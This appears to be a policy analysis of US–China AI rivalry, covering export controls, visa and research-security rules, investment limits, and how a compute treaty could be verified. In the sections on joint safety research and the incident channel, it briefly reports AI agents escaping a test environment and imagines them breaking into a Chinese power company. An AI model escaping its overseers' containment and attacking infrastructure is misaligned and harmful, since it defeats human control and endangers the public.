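On 7 July Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and others to discuss export controls on both closed and open models. FDD's account describes simple licences for weaker models and closer monitoring of the strongest ones. One reason was concern about the newest systems' hacking ability, which apparently also led to the order against Anthropic.

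China has had rules on the release of AI models since 2023, and Compliance Week expects that it could extend them to exports with a few additions. Controls on open models would be harder to design, because an export licence does little to restrict a model that anyone can download. China would have to stop companies from publishing the weights of their best models, and would lose much of the foreign influence it has gained from open models.

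So far it has not done that. President Xi backed open source later in July, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, though Alibaba has kept those of Qwen4-Max secret. If Beijing changed course, a foreign government that relies on Chinese open models as insurance against Washington could keep its copies, but they would soon be out of date.

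## Limits on researchers and joint research

Licences for chips and models do little to stop the spread of what people know. A researcher who trains at an American university and then moves to Beijing takes along skills that customs checks cannot detect. Governments therefore also screen foreign researchers and restrict which institutions their own universities can work with. Officials designed most of these rules to protect military technology in general, and AI is one of several fields they cover.

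### Visas for Chinese students

The main American restriction dates from May 2020. *Proclamation 10043* (Trump, 2020) bars Chinese citizens from entering on a student or exchange visa if they receive money from an organisation that "implements or supports" China's "military-civil fusion strategy", or have ever worked, studied or done research at one. This strategy uses civilian technology to strengthen China's armed forces. Undergraduates are exempt, and officials can make exceptions for people in harmless fields or whose entry would serve the national interest. The ban has no end date. The State Department decides who falls under it and had revoked more than 1,000 visas by September 2020, according to The Express Tribune's *US has canceled more than 1,000 visas for Chinese nationals* (2020).

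An applicant who has done nothing wrong can fail this test, because it depends on the institution. The proclamation does not name the institutions. The immigration law firm Chodorow Law Offices argues in *Department of Defense Blacklist Will Lead to F and J Visa Denials* that the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies" now gives some guidance. The June 2026 version has 188 companies, including Alibaba and Baidu, which the Pentagon listed because of their links to China's industry ministry. Alibaba has sued to get off the list.

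If the firm is right, a consular officer could refuse a doctoral student a visa for having once worked at Alibaba. The policy is hard to reconcile with the chip rules, since BIS licensed H200 chips for Tencent while Tencent was on the same list. The US could therefore treat a listed company's former intern more strictly than the company itself.

In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a much broader policy. The government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with connections to the Communist Party or "studying in critical fields", according to WBHM's *Rubio says U.S. will ‘aggressively’ revoke visas for many Chinese students*. Rubio did not define either category in his statement. Trump has since said several times that Chinese students are welcome.

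Chinese citizens received 40,034 student visas in the summer of 2025, 34% fewer than a year earlier, according to Center for Immigration Studies figures quoted in LaChance's *Student Visas From China and India Cut in Half Under Trump* (2026). The center is a think tank that favours less immigration. Visas for Indians fell by about 62% in the same months, according to Sing Tao Headline's *美拒发签证10年新高华留学生大减34% 官媒抨国安为名搞限制* (2026). None of these security rules target India, so most of the Chinese decline probably comes from the general tightening of immigration.

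The number of Chinese students in the United States fell by 4% in the 2025–26 academic year, to 254,458, of whom 114,043 were graduate students, according to IIE's *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students in 2025-2026 School Year* (2026). Huxiu's *中国赴美留学少了一半，全球首次大降温，最新门户开放报告数据惊人* (2026) puts the total almost a third below its peak and the share studying mathematics or computing at 23.3%. That would be about 59,000 people, too many for any security agency to examine closely.

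In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security tried to limit all student visas to four years, with extensions at officials' discretion, though many doctorates take longer. *China hints at retaliation after US tightens student and journalist visa rules* (Chen, 2026) describes a Chinese applicant for a computer science doctorate who no longer knew whether to go. Beijing called the rules discriminatory, which was fair about a 90-day limit for Chinese journalists but not about the student limit, which applied to every nationality.

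Federal judge F. Dennis Saylor blocked the Department of Homeland Security's four-year cap on student visa stays in September and struck it down on 16 November, though the government can still appeal (Higher Ed Dive's *DHS' 4-year cap on student visa stays struck down by federal judge*). In the September ruling, Saylor wrote that the claim that national security required the cap "borders on the absurd". The department had relied on a few incidents that the cap would not have prevented, according to Higher Ed Dive's *4-year visa cap for international students halted by federal judge*.

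In October the department also proposed fees of up to $100,000 for each foreign graduate whom a college recommends for Optional Practical Training, which lets graduates work in America for up to three years. Higher Ed Dive's *International student enrollment fell 2.7% in 2025-26* reports that many colleges say they could not pay. More than 61,000 Chinese graduates were in the program in 2025–26. The fee would be counterproductive as a security measure, because it would push people to leave just after American universities had trained them.

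### Laboratories and the exemption for open research

The deemed export rule mostly doesn't apply to university laboratories because it exempts fundamental research. A laboratory can lose the exemption if it accepts secrecy conditions, such as letting a company that funds a project block publication of the results. The exemption covers only information, so a professor still needs a licence to ship a controlled instrument to China.

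The rule mainly affects companies. Lutnick's order, for example, cut off Anthropic's foreign employees from Fable. Exempting open research is sensible if secrets matter more than published results, but Congress has partly abandoned that approach by restricting open research through its funding.

### Joint research and the Pentagon's blacklist

The defence law for fiscal 2025 bars the Pentagon from funding fundamental research that a university does with an academic institution on a government blacklist, or with anyone who works there. Congress extended the ban to 2026 funds. The Pentagon can waive it in individual cases, according to Mondaq's *The Pentagon Gives 30 Universities Two Weeks To Audit And Report* (2026). A professor can still do the same research with other funding.

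The Section 1286 list is a blacklist of 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran. The Department of War, as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, describes it as a way to counter unauthorised technology transfers. The July 2026 update added Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Shandong universities, three of China's most prominent civilian research universities according to Kharon, a company that analyses sanctions and security risks.

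*US urged to end research cooperation curbs* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, reports that 88 of the institutions are Chinese. It quotes a researcher at a Chinese trade institute who objects that the list now extends beyond universities traditionally associated with defence. This is true, but a civilian university can also do military work. In a statement quoted in Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’*, the Pentagon says that every listed institution has "been confirmed to engage in activities" that make misuse of American-funded research more likely, but that wording covers very different degrees of risk.

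In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong used OpenAI's o1 to improve one of Alibaba's models. They needed only access to o1, so a ban on joint projects with Americans would not have stopped them.

On 17 August the Pentagon ordered 30 American universities to audit their foreign partnerships within two weeks or risk losing future federal research funding. They had to look for ties to institutions on the list and to successors of the Confucius Institutes, which taught Chinese language and culture with Beijing's support. They also had to check whether they had exposed sensitive or export-controlled research, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scrutinizes foreign research ties at 30 US academic institutions* (2026). The American Council on Education, which represents universities, complained that the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence.

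In October the Pentagon declared the audits a success. All 30 universities had dealt with their ties to listed institutions and had taken more than 80 "termination-related actions" (The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Announces Research Security Mitigation Results From Academic Institutions*). Some were precautionary and involved unlisted institutions. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon* (2026) points out that press reports did not give the number of these. The Pentagon did not say that the audits had found any stolen research, so the number of actions measures universities' compliance rather than any improvement in security.

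A narrow funding ban can have a much wider effect when universities fear losing money. The University of Illinois told its researchers to use "extreme caution" before starting or continuing even informal collaborations with listed institutions. Even a scientist with no Pentagon grant may decide a joint paper is not worth the trouble.

Some members of Congress want to forbid collaboration outright. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. It would ban Americans from doing AI research in China or with Chinese institutions, importing AI technology from China or exporting it there, and investing in Chinese AI. Critics thought the import ban was so broad that it could make downloading a DeepSeek model a crime. Congress has not passed the bill.

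The House also tried to add the SAFE Research Act to the 2026 defence law. The act would have denied science funding from any federal agency to researchers who had recently worked with certain Chinese institutions. Negotiators dropped it from the final text. So far, Congress has put conditions on Pentagon money but has not banned AI collaboration in general.

### Limits on investment

Investors can also pass on expertise, as when an American venture capital firm helps a start-up recruit engineers, find customers and avoid other companies' mistakes. Since January 2025 Treasury rules have barred Americans from making certain investments in Chinese companies that develop AI for military or mass-surveillance purposes, or that train a model with more than 10^25 operations, the same threshold as in the EU's AI Act. Investors must notify the Treasury about some smaller projects. The rules mostly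 concern private deals, such as buying a stake in a start-up or forming a joint venture, and exempt most trading in public shares.

Congress gave this system a firmer legal basis in December 2025 with the COINS Act, part of the 2026 defence law. Cleary Trade Watch's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026) explains that, under the act, companies on the Pentagon's military list can also be added to a Treasury list. Americans are barred from buying or selling shares of companies on the Treasury list. American investors can trade securities of both Alibaba and Baidu.

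A ban on trading these shares would do little to stop the flow of expertise. Someone who buys Alibaba shares in New York usually buys them from another investor and has no contact with Alibaba's engineers. The ban could make it harder for the company to raise money, but the limits on private deals are better suited to stopping Americans from teaching Chinese companies how to build AI.

### How other Western governments screen researchers

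America's allies disagree about whether to examine the person, the project or the institution:

| | Who or what is checked | Who decides | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | foreign postgraduates and researchers in sensitive subjects | Foreign Office | students since 2007, researchers since 2021 |
| Canada | research teams seeking federal grants in sensitive fields, including AI | federal research funders | since May 2024 |
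| Australia | supply of controlled technology to foreigners inside the country | Department of Defence | law since September 2024, penalties since March 2025 |
| Netherlands | people who want access to sensitive knowledge | a government screening body | draft law published in 2025 |
| European Union | organisations that want to join projects in Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme | European Commission | Chinese organisations excluded from "innovation actions" |

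Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) is the closest of these to the American visa ban. Applicants need a certificate before they can apply for a visa, unless they come from an exempt country such as the United States, Japan or an EU member. Officials look at the proposed research as well as the applicant's background. ATAS can therefore stop someone from joining a project even if the university plans to publish the results.

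Canada's policy is easier for a researcher to satisfy than the American proclamation. Federal funders reject a project in a listed field if anyone on the team is currently affiliated with, or supported by, an institution on a published list of military and security bodies. Researchers can check the list before they apply, and those who give up an affiliation can apply again, whereas under the American proclamation a job that ended many years ago can still count against them. The Canadian policy covers only federal grants, so a professor there can do the same work with private money.

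Australia's law works much like the American deemed export rule. The Australian law exempts fundamental research. It also exempts recipients who come from a list of friendly countries, including the United States and Britain, so it mostly affects people from other countries, such as China.

The Dutch draft would create a national screening system. Universities have so far had to assess most applicants themselves, without an intelligence service to tell them whether a Chinese institute works for the army.

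The EU leaves most screening to its member states. In May 2024 they agreed a non-binding recommendation on research security that does not single out any country. The EU is stricter about research it funds, and excludes Chinese organisations from "innovation actions", the projects closest to a commercial product. This protects the results that a company could use soonest and leaves more room for joint work on basic science.

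### Who stays and who leaves

Whether such limits help the West depends partly on what Chinese researchers do after their training. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed up a sample that the Paulson Institute, an American think tank, had drawn from NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference. The institute had picked 175 of the conference's 1,428 papers at random and traced their 675 authors, 100 of whom had earned their first degrees in China and were working or studying at American institutions.

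By 2025, 87 of the 100 researchers were still at American institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese ones, and three had gone elsewhere. Of those who stayed, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors. Because the sample is small, the true share of such researchers still at American institutions could plausibly be from about 79% to 92%. An earlier study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology similarly found that nine in ten Chinese citizens with American doctorates in AI stayed for at least five years (*A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I.*). That study covered the years up to 2018, before the visa ban.

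American AI depends heavily on researchers of Chinese origin. Qian puts them at 35.7% of the top group in the United States in 2025. In the 2019 sample, they made up 27% of those at American institutions, though the two figures may not be based on the same method.

The ten who went to China had an unusually large effect. Two founded companies, two took senior positions at large technology firms, and five became professors at leading universities. One founder, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University before starting Moonshot, the maker of Kimi. A survey reported by The Washington Times (2025) identified other heads of Chinese AI research who had trained at American universities or worked for American companies, and found that Washington had sanctioned none of them.

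If the United States had refused visas to all 100, it would have denied American training to the ten who left, but it would also have lost the 87 who stayed, some of whom would have worked in China instead. On these numbers, a blanket ban would be justified only if each person who left mattered roughly nine times as much as each one who stayed. Yang may well have mattered that much. But he was a recent graduate of Tsinghua University when he applied, and a visa officer could hardly have known that he would found one of China's leading AI companies.

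This evidence covers people who were already established by 2019, and fewer may be arriving now. Sheehan and Zhuang report that the share of sampled conference authors with first degrees from China rose from 29% in 2019 to nearly half in 2022. Over the same period, the share of authors at Chinese institutions rose from 11% to 28%, while the share at American institutions fell from 59% to 42%. 80,000 Hours also says that more of China's top researchers are staying in China.

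American policy explains only part of this. China now has companies that work near the frontier, so ambitious graduates no longer have to emigrate to do interesting research. But Qian notes that Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much as American ones and have less compute for experiments. Better pay and more compute may have kept AI researchers in the United States even as other scientists left.

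### What earlier enforcement did

In 2018 the Trump administration began the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against espionage and intellectual property theft. Several prosecutions of Chinese researchers collapsed, and the Biden administration ended the programme in 2022 after complaints that it targeted people because of their origin. In a 2021 survey that Sheehan and Zhuang cite, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the US government. Studies also found that the number of Chinese-born scientists leaving the United States for China rose sharply across many fields.

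The enforcement was probably one cause of those departures, but it coincided with the pandemic. Both governments restricted travel, and in 2025 flights between the two countries were still below 30% of their earlier level. The studies therefore cannot show how many scientists left because they feared investigators.

Lawyers report that the pressure has returned. *'China Initiative 2.0'* (Seth, 2026) reports that Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor, spoke in June 2026 of a "large uptick" in investigations of researchers with links to China. Most had not led to charges. Defence lawyers see more of these cases than anyone else, so Fisher is well informed about individual cases but less reliable on the national trend. In November the Chinese consulate in Los Angeles warned travellers about Honolulu airport, where it said American officers had searched people's devices, revoked their visas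 and deported them (Global Times, *Chinese consulate warns Chinese nationals of arbitrary questioning, detention risks*, 2026). The consulate is not neutral, but students deciding where to do a doctorate may still believe its warning.

### Is screening worth the cost?

The case for screening is strongest for people with real military ties. The White House argued in 2020 that Beijing was using graduate students to steal American technology. Even if very few students do this, a government has little reason to train a Chinese army officer in machine learning. The United States loses little by refusing such an officer, who would probably have gone home afterwards.

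The case for restricting researchers gets weaker as the categories get wider. "Connections to the Chinese Communist Party" could apply to a large part of China's educated population, since the party has around 100 million members. An affiliation with a university as big as Fudan is very weak evidence of what someone worked on. Broad rules also take up time that investigators could spend looking for actual spies.

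Much of what makes a researcher productive is never published, such as which experiments failed or how to keep a large training run from going wrong. People learn these things by working together. Yang's years at Carnegie Mellon presumably taught him more than he could have learned from reading its papers. Critics argue that open publication makes these limits futile, because anyone in Shanghai can read a Stanford paper the day it appears, but their argument holds only for the results in the paper.

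The most valuable unpublished knowledge is now in companies, and university screening protects it only indirectly. A government worried about AGI would do more to protect this knowledge by checking who can see the training code at a frontier laboratory than by ending a joint project at a state university. But such checks can't stop an engineer from leaving the company and legally taking general experience to a competitor.

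A student who fails to get a visa in 2026 would not have finished a doctorate until about 2031. If AGI arrives before then, keeping new students out would do little to slow China and would cause little immediate harm to American laboratories. Qian similarly concludes that talent flows would not matter much during a short slowdown. Driving away people who already work in those laboratories would have a much quicker effect, and nearly all of the benefit would go to China or other countries that took them in.

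Broad limits could also reduce joint work on safety. Suppose an American university and Fudan wanted to study how to stop AI agents from escaping a test environment, a problem that could hurt both countries. The Pentagon could not fund the project without a waiver, and the American partners might avoid it even if somebody else paid. Exempting all safety research would be risky because some of it has military uses. For example, a method for finding a model's weaknesses can also help an attacker. Congress could instead let researchers work openly with Chinese colleagues on a few named subjects, such as tests for loss of control, as long as they shared no model weights or secret code.

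## Agreements with China

If China slowed its AI development as much as the United States did, the American lead would not shrink, however long the slowdown lasted. That is the main attraction of a limit that both countries accept. However, each government would need a way to check that the other was complying. So far the two have agreed to talk about the risks of AI, but not to limit anything.

### What the two governments have agreed

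The United States and China held an official dialogue on AI in May 2024, under President Biden, and then none for more than two years. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls this gap remarkable, given how fast AI had advanced. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to resume talks, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

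Xi visited Washington in September. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) repeats the White House's summary of the results. The two countries set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, using "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. They also "agreed to establish" a channel for reporting AI incidents, so the channel did not yet exist.

Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose AI agents escaped from an American test, as OpenAI's did in July, and broke into a Chinese power company. Washington has no clear way to assure Beijing that such a break-in is not a deliberate attack, as the researcher Christopher LaRoche points out in a quote in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it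 unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. Until the governments settle that, an official who discovers a break-in will not know whether to use the channel.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump told reporters that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not explain what these would be or when negotiations would start.

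The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, was a little more specific. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) covers his interview with CNBC that day. In the wording from Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The first rule would require a person to be involved when a single drone chooses a target, but the second could let the drone choose on its own.

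VOA reported that neither rule appeared in any written statement after the talks. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer who approves a hundred targets in a minute has little control over the decisions, despite being involved in them.

| 2026 | What they agreed | Written record |
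|---|---|---|
| May | to hold a dialogue on AI | Chinese foreign ministry |
| September | the dialogue and a channel for incidents | both governments |
| November | more cooperation on AI | Chinese account of the meeting |
| November | "joint guardrails" | none; Trump told reporters |
| November | human involvement in military decisions | none; Bessent told CNBC |

Trump's own remarks make it hard to know how seriously to take the guardrails. In VOA's version of his speech at the Shenzhen summit, he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" about a day before he announced them. If VOA has the word "globalist" right, he was dismissing international rules.

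### What China says it wants

Xi has publicly said that the two countries should cooperate on AI and stop obstructing each other. In Washington he urged them to use their strengths "rather than guard against each other", according to People's Daily Online's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026). In Shenzhen he called for coordination against safety risks so that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Like the first of Burnham's principles, this call for human control could mean a strict limit or almost nothing. Neither article mentions a cap on how fast or how far laboratories may go.

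Beijing reacted angrily to Amodei's September essay on pacing, but in it he also asked Washington to keep chips from China. The reaction is therefore weak evidence of how China would answer an offer to slow down together on equal terms.

China's objection to export controls is much clearer. The South China Morning Post reports that in June the *People's Daily* warned against an "AI Iron Curtain" that would divide the technology into rival spheres. When the US Commerce Department restricted rented chips on 16 November, China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

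The two governments may also want different things from the talks. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side of the earlier dialogue and treated it as a way to manage security risks, while China seemed to see it more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had once been. If that is still so, Beijing gets much of what it wants by holding meetings, even if they never produce a limit.

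In July 2026, China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, which has 29 members, none of them a major Western democracy. It may help China spread its technology and standards in poorer countries. But without the United States, it cannot limit the leading laboratories, and Washington is unlikely to admit its inspectors. An agreement on the pace of AI development is more likely to come from direct talks or from the G20, where Burnham wants to present his compact.

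### How inspectors could check a shared limit

Most proposals for a treaty limit the compute that a developer may use to train a model, because inspectors can count chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared the enforcement measures in eight such proposals. Put in order, the main ones would work like this:

1. **Register the chips.** Manufacturers give each AI chip an identity number and report every sale.
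2. **Inspect the factories.** Inspectors count the chips as they leave and follow them to a data centre.
3. **Inspect the data centres.** Governments gather their chips in declared sites, where inspectors and tamper-proof cameras watch them.
4. **Report large training runs.** Developers declare each run in advance, and inspectors check that the chips did what the developer said.
5. **Search for hidden sites.** Intelligence agencies use satellites, electricity records, sales records and informants.

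Registration would be fairly easy for American-designed chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thinks a basic registry could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Belfield adds that each controlled nuclear item has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips have one to three.

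Inspectors could check a random sample of chips rather than every one. Suppose a country registered a million chips and secretly moved 20,000 of them, or 2%. An inspector who checked 150 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.98^150), as long as the country could not replace it before the inspector arrived.

Checking what the chips do is harder. In one method, the developer saves copies of the model's weights at intervals during training, along with the training data. The inspector picks two consecutive copies at random, repeats the training between them on a trusted machine, and checks whether the result matches the second copy. A developer who lied about the run would probably fail this test. But the inspector would handle the company's most valuable secrets, which neither Anthropic nor DeepSeek would want to show to a rival country.

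Software can also estimate what chips are doing from their power use and network traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites classifiers that recognised AI training 95% of the time, though nobody has systematically tested them on operators trying to disguise their work.

A tamper-resistant meter inside each chip would reveal less about the model. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those a treaty needs most, including such meters, are the least developed. By one estimate he cites, chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years to install them widely. If work began now, they would be common between mid-2032 and late 2034. A treaty before then would have to rely mainly on people and cameras, and on switching chips off where those were not enough. Inspectors can confirm that chips are off without learning anything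 about the model.

### The problem of hidden data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten think searching for hidden chips would fail first. Satellites can reliably find a data centre that draws more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, because its cooling equipment is unusually large. One program that searches satellite images found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling units like those on a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

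Those figures apply only if nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government could secretly run sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Sales records help, but researchers have traced only 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect around a million to remain unaccounted for after further work.

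How much this matters depends on where the treaty sets its limit. An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If training used 40% of that, hidden sites would take this long to reach different limits:

| Limit on training operations | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^26 | 10 months | 29 days |
| 10^27 | 8 years | 10 months |

Two of the eight proposals would ban training above 10^27 operations. A site small enough to avoid detection by satellite would take too long to exceed that limit to be useful, though a larger, well-concealed site could do it in time. Two other proposals set the limit at 10^25 operations or lower, which a small hidden site could exceed within a month.

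A limit would also have to fall over time. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a model that needs 10^27 operations today would need only 10^26 seven months to two years from now. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, therefore thinks a restraint lasting more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research too. That would be even harder to check, since inspectors would have to interview scientists about their work.

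Barnett also warns that an agreement could come too late. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Once a dangerous model exists, nobody can prove to a rival that every copy is gone, because its weights fit on an ordinary hard drive.

The Pentagon and the Chinese army would both be reluctant to admit the other country's inspectors to their military sites, but any site closed to inspectors might hold a large number of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten do not cover how the two governments would satisfy each other about such sites. A treaty might have to accept some hidden compute and set its limits so that cheating would gain a country little.

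### Trading chips for inspections

Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which an international agency would certify that a country's rules prevented unsafe AI training. Only certified countries could import the most advanced chips. The proposal is modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries give up nuclear weapons and may receive help with civilian nuclear power.

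Unlike present policy, the scheme would let China earn relief from the controls. Under Amodei's approach, Washington would keep them in place while it sought coordination on safety. Belfield admits that Beijing might still see the scheme as hostile, but argues that it at least offers "a path for loosening this restriction".

Belfield's September 2024 plan depends on China needing foreign chips, so Beijing has less reason to join as Huawei's chips improve. The Chinese government would presumably also demand inspections of data centres in Virginia and Texas, which no American administration has offered.

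Since then, Washington has used chips to bargain for money. In the H200 deal, Trump secured a share of the revenue for the government but did not ask China to limit or report any training. In September 2026, American officials ruled out trading away export controls for concessions, according to The Tribune's *Trump receives Xi Jinping at White House, highlights "truly great friendship"*.

Trump has since weakened the offer further. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, he suggested in a Fox News interview around the Shenzhen summit that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the best. If Beijing expects to get them anyway, it has little reason to accept inspectors in return. It may also doubt any American promise to keep selling, since Washington has changed its rules so often that Chatham House calls them "inconsistent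 and mercurial".

### Do restrictions help or hinder an agreement?

Supporters of restrictions argue that a chip shortage gives China a reason to bargain, and that cheating is easier to detect when a country has fewer chips. Critics reply that restrictions destroy trust and push China to build a separate supply chain that no outsider can monitor. The two views predict different things:

| | Supporters expect | Critics expect |
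|---|---|---|
| After new controls | China offers something to have them eased | China pulls back from talks |
| Chinese AI chips | few, and mostly foreign-made | many, from closed Chinese factories |
| Tracking | easier | harder |

The critics' prediction about talks has not held up well so far. Three days after the rule on rented chips, Xi met Trump for their third summit of the year. Xi had greeted him at the airport, which CNA says he had never done for another foreign leader. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks China courts Trump because it needs to stop a spiral of new controls (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). The gap in AI talks between 2024 and 2026 fits the critics' prediction better, but it coincided with a change of president and a trade war.

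Supporters can therefore say that restrictions have made Beijing more eager to talk, but they cannot yet show that China will accept limits on AI in exchange for chips. China's account of the Shenzhen meeting did not mention chips. Its strongest bargaining tools are rare earths and other minerals, which it has used to resist controls without offering anything on AI.

Beijing also blocked H200 chips at the border, although Chinese companies had asked to buy millions. This is the best evidence against the idea that a chip shortage will make China bargain, because the government refused chips that would have eased the shortage. It evidently cares more about ending its dependence on American chips than about its laboratories' immediate needs. The evidence is still limited, since no American government has offered China the best chips in return for a verified limit.

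Restrictions make chips easier to track in some ways and harder in others. A smaller stock of chips is easier to count, and the November rule makes suppliers find out who uses rented ones. But restrictions also lead to smuggling, and Barnett notes that smuggled chips may leave none of the records that investigators would normally follow. A Blackwell chip that reached China through a front company in Singapore may have no known buyer, unlike an H200 sold under licence.

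The critics have a stronger case about a separate supply chain, although the controls are only part of the reason for it. DeepSeek is already training its next model on Huawei chips. Koopmanschap and Barten's plan for controlling new chips depends on a few suppliers such as TSMC and ASML, so it becomes less effective as China makes more chips without them.

Outsiders can monitor Chinese chip production to some extent. A factory for advanced chips is enormous, and Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently build one in secret. American satellites could locate it, but counting the chips it made would require inspectors, who would need China's permission to enter. ASML's service staff already work inside Chinese factories, so the company presumably knows much about what those factories can produce. The MATCH Act could end that work and make outsiders' estimates of Chinese output less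 accurate.

This suggests that chips give Washington more leverage in a negotiation now than they will later. If it wants to trade them for inspections, each year of Chinese progress in chipmaking reduces what it can ask for. A government that expects AGI before 2030 might reasonably refuse to sell the chips on any terms, but it should not count on them as leverage afterwards.

### What could come first

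Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thought that confidence in the American lead made Trump more willing to hold talks, which supports the argument for gaining a lead before negotiating.

Smaller agreements would need less trust. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) goes further and proposes that a neutral technical body set common tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. Websites that distribute open-weight models would then refuse any foreign model that had not passed. Both countries might gain from this, because each is already discouraging use of the other's models. Chinese authorities, for example, have told users to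 remove Anthropic's models, which they say let the United States spy on them.

Common tests would not limit the pace of development inside laboratories. To limit it, the two governments could begin with a trial in which each let the other count the chips in one commercial data centre. The sites would hold no military secrets, and both governments would learn whether their inspectors could do the count.

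Trump and Xi will have another chance to make a written agreement at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, which Xi has said he intends to attend. The incident channel is the easiest place to start, though they would need to define an incident, name the officials who would respond, and set a reporting deadline. The US-China trade truce expires less than four weeks later, on 10 January, and the new Congress may by then be pressing for tighter chip controls.
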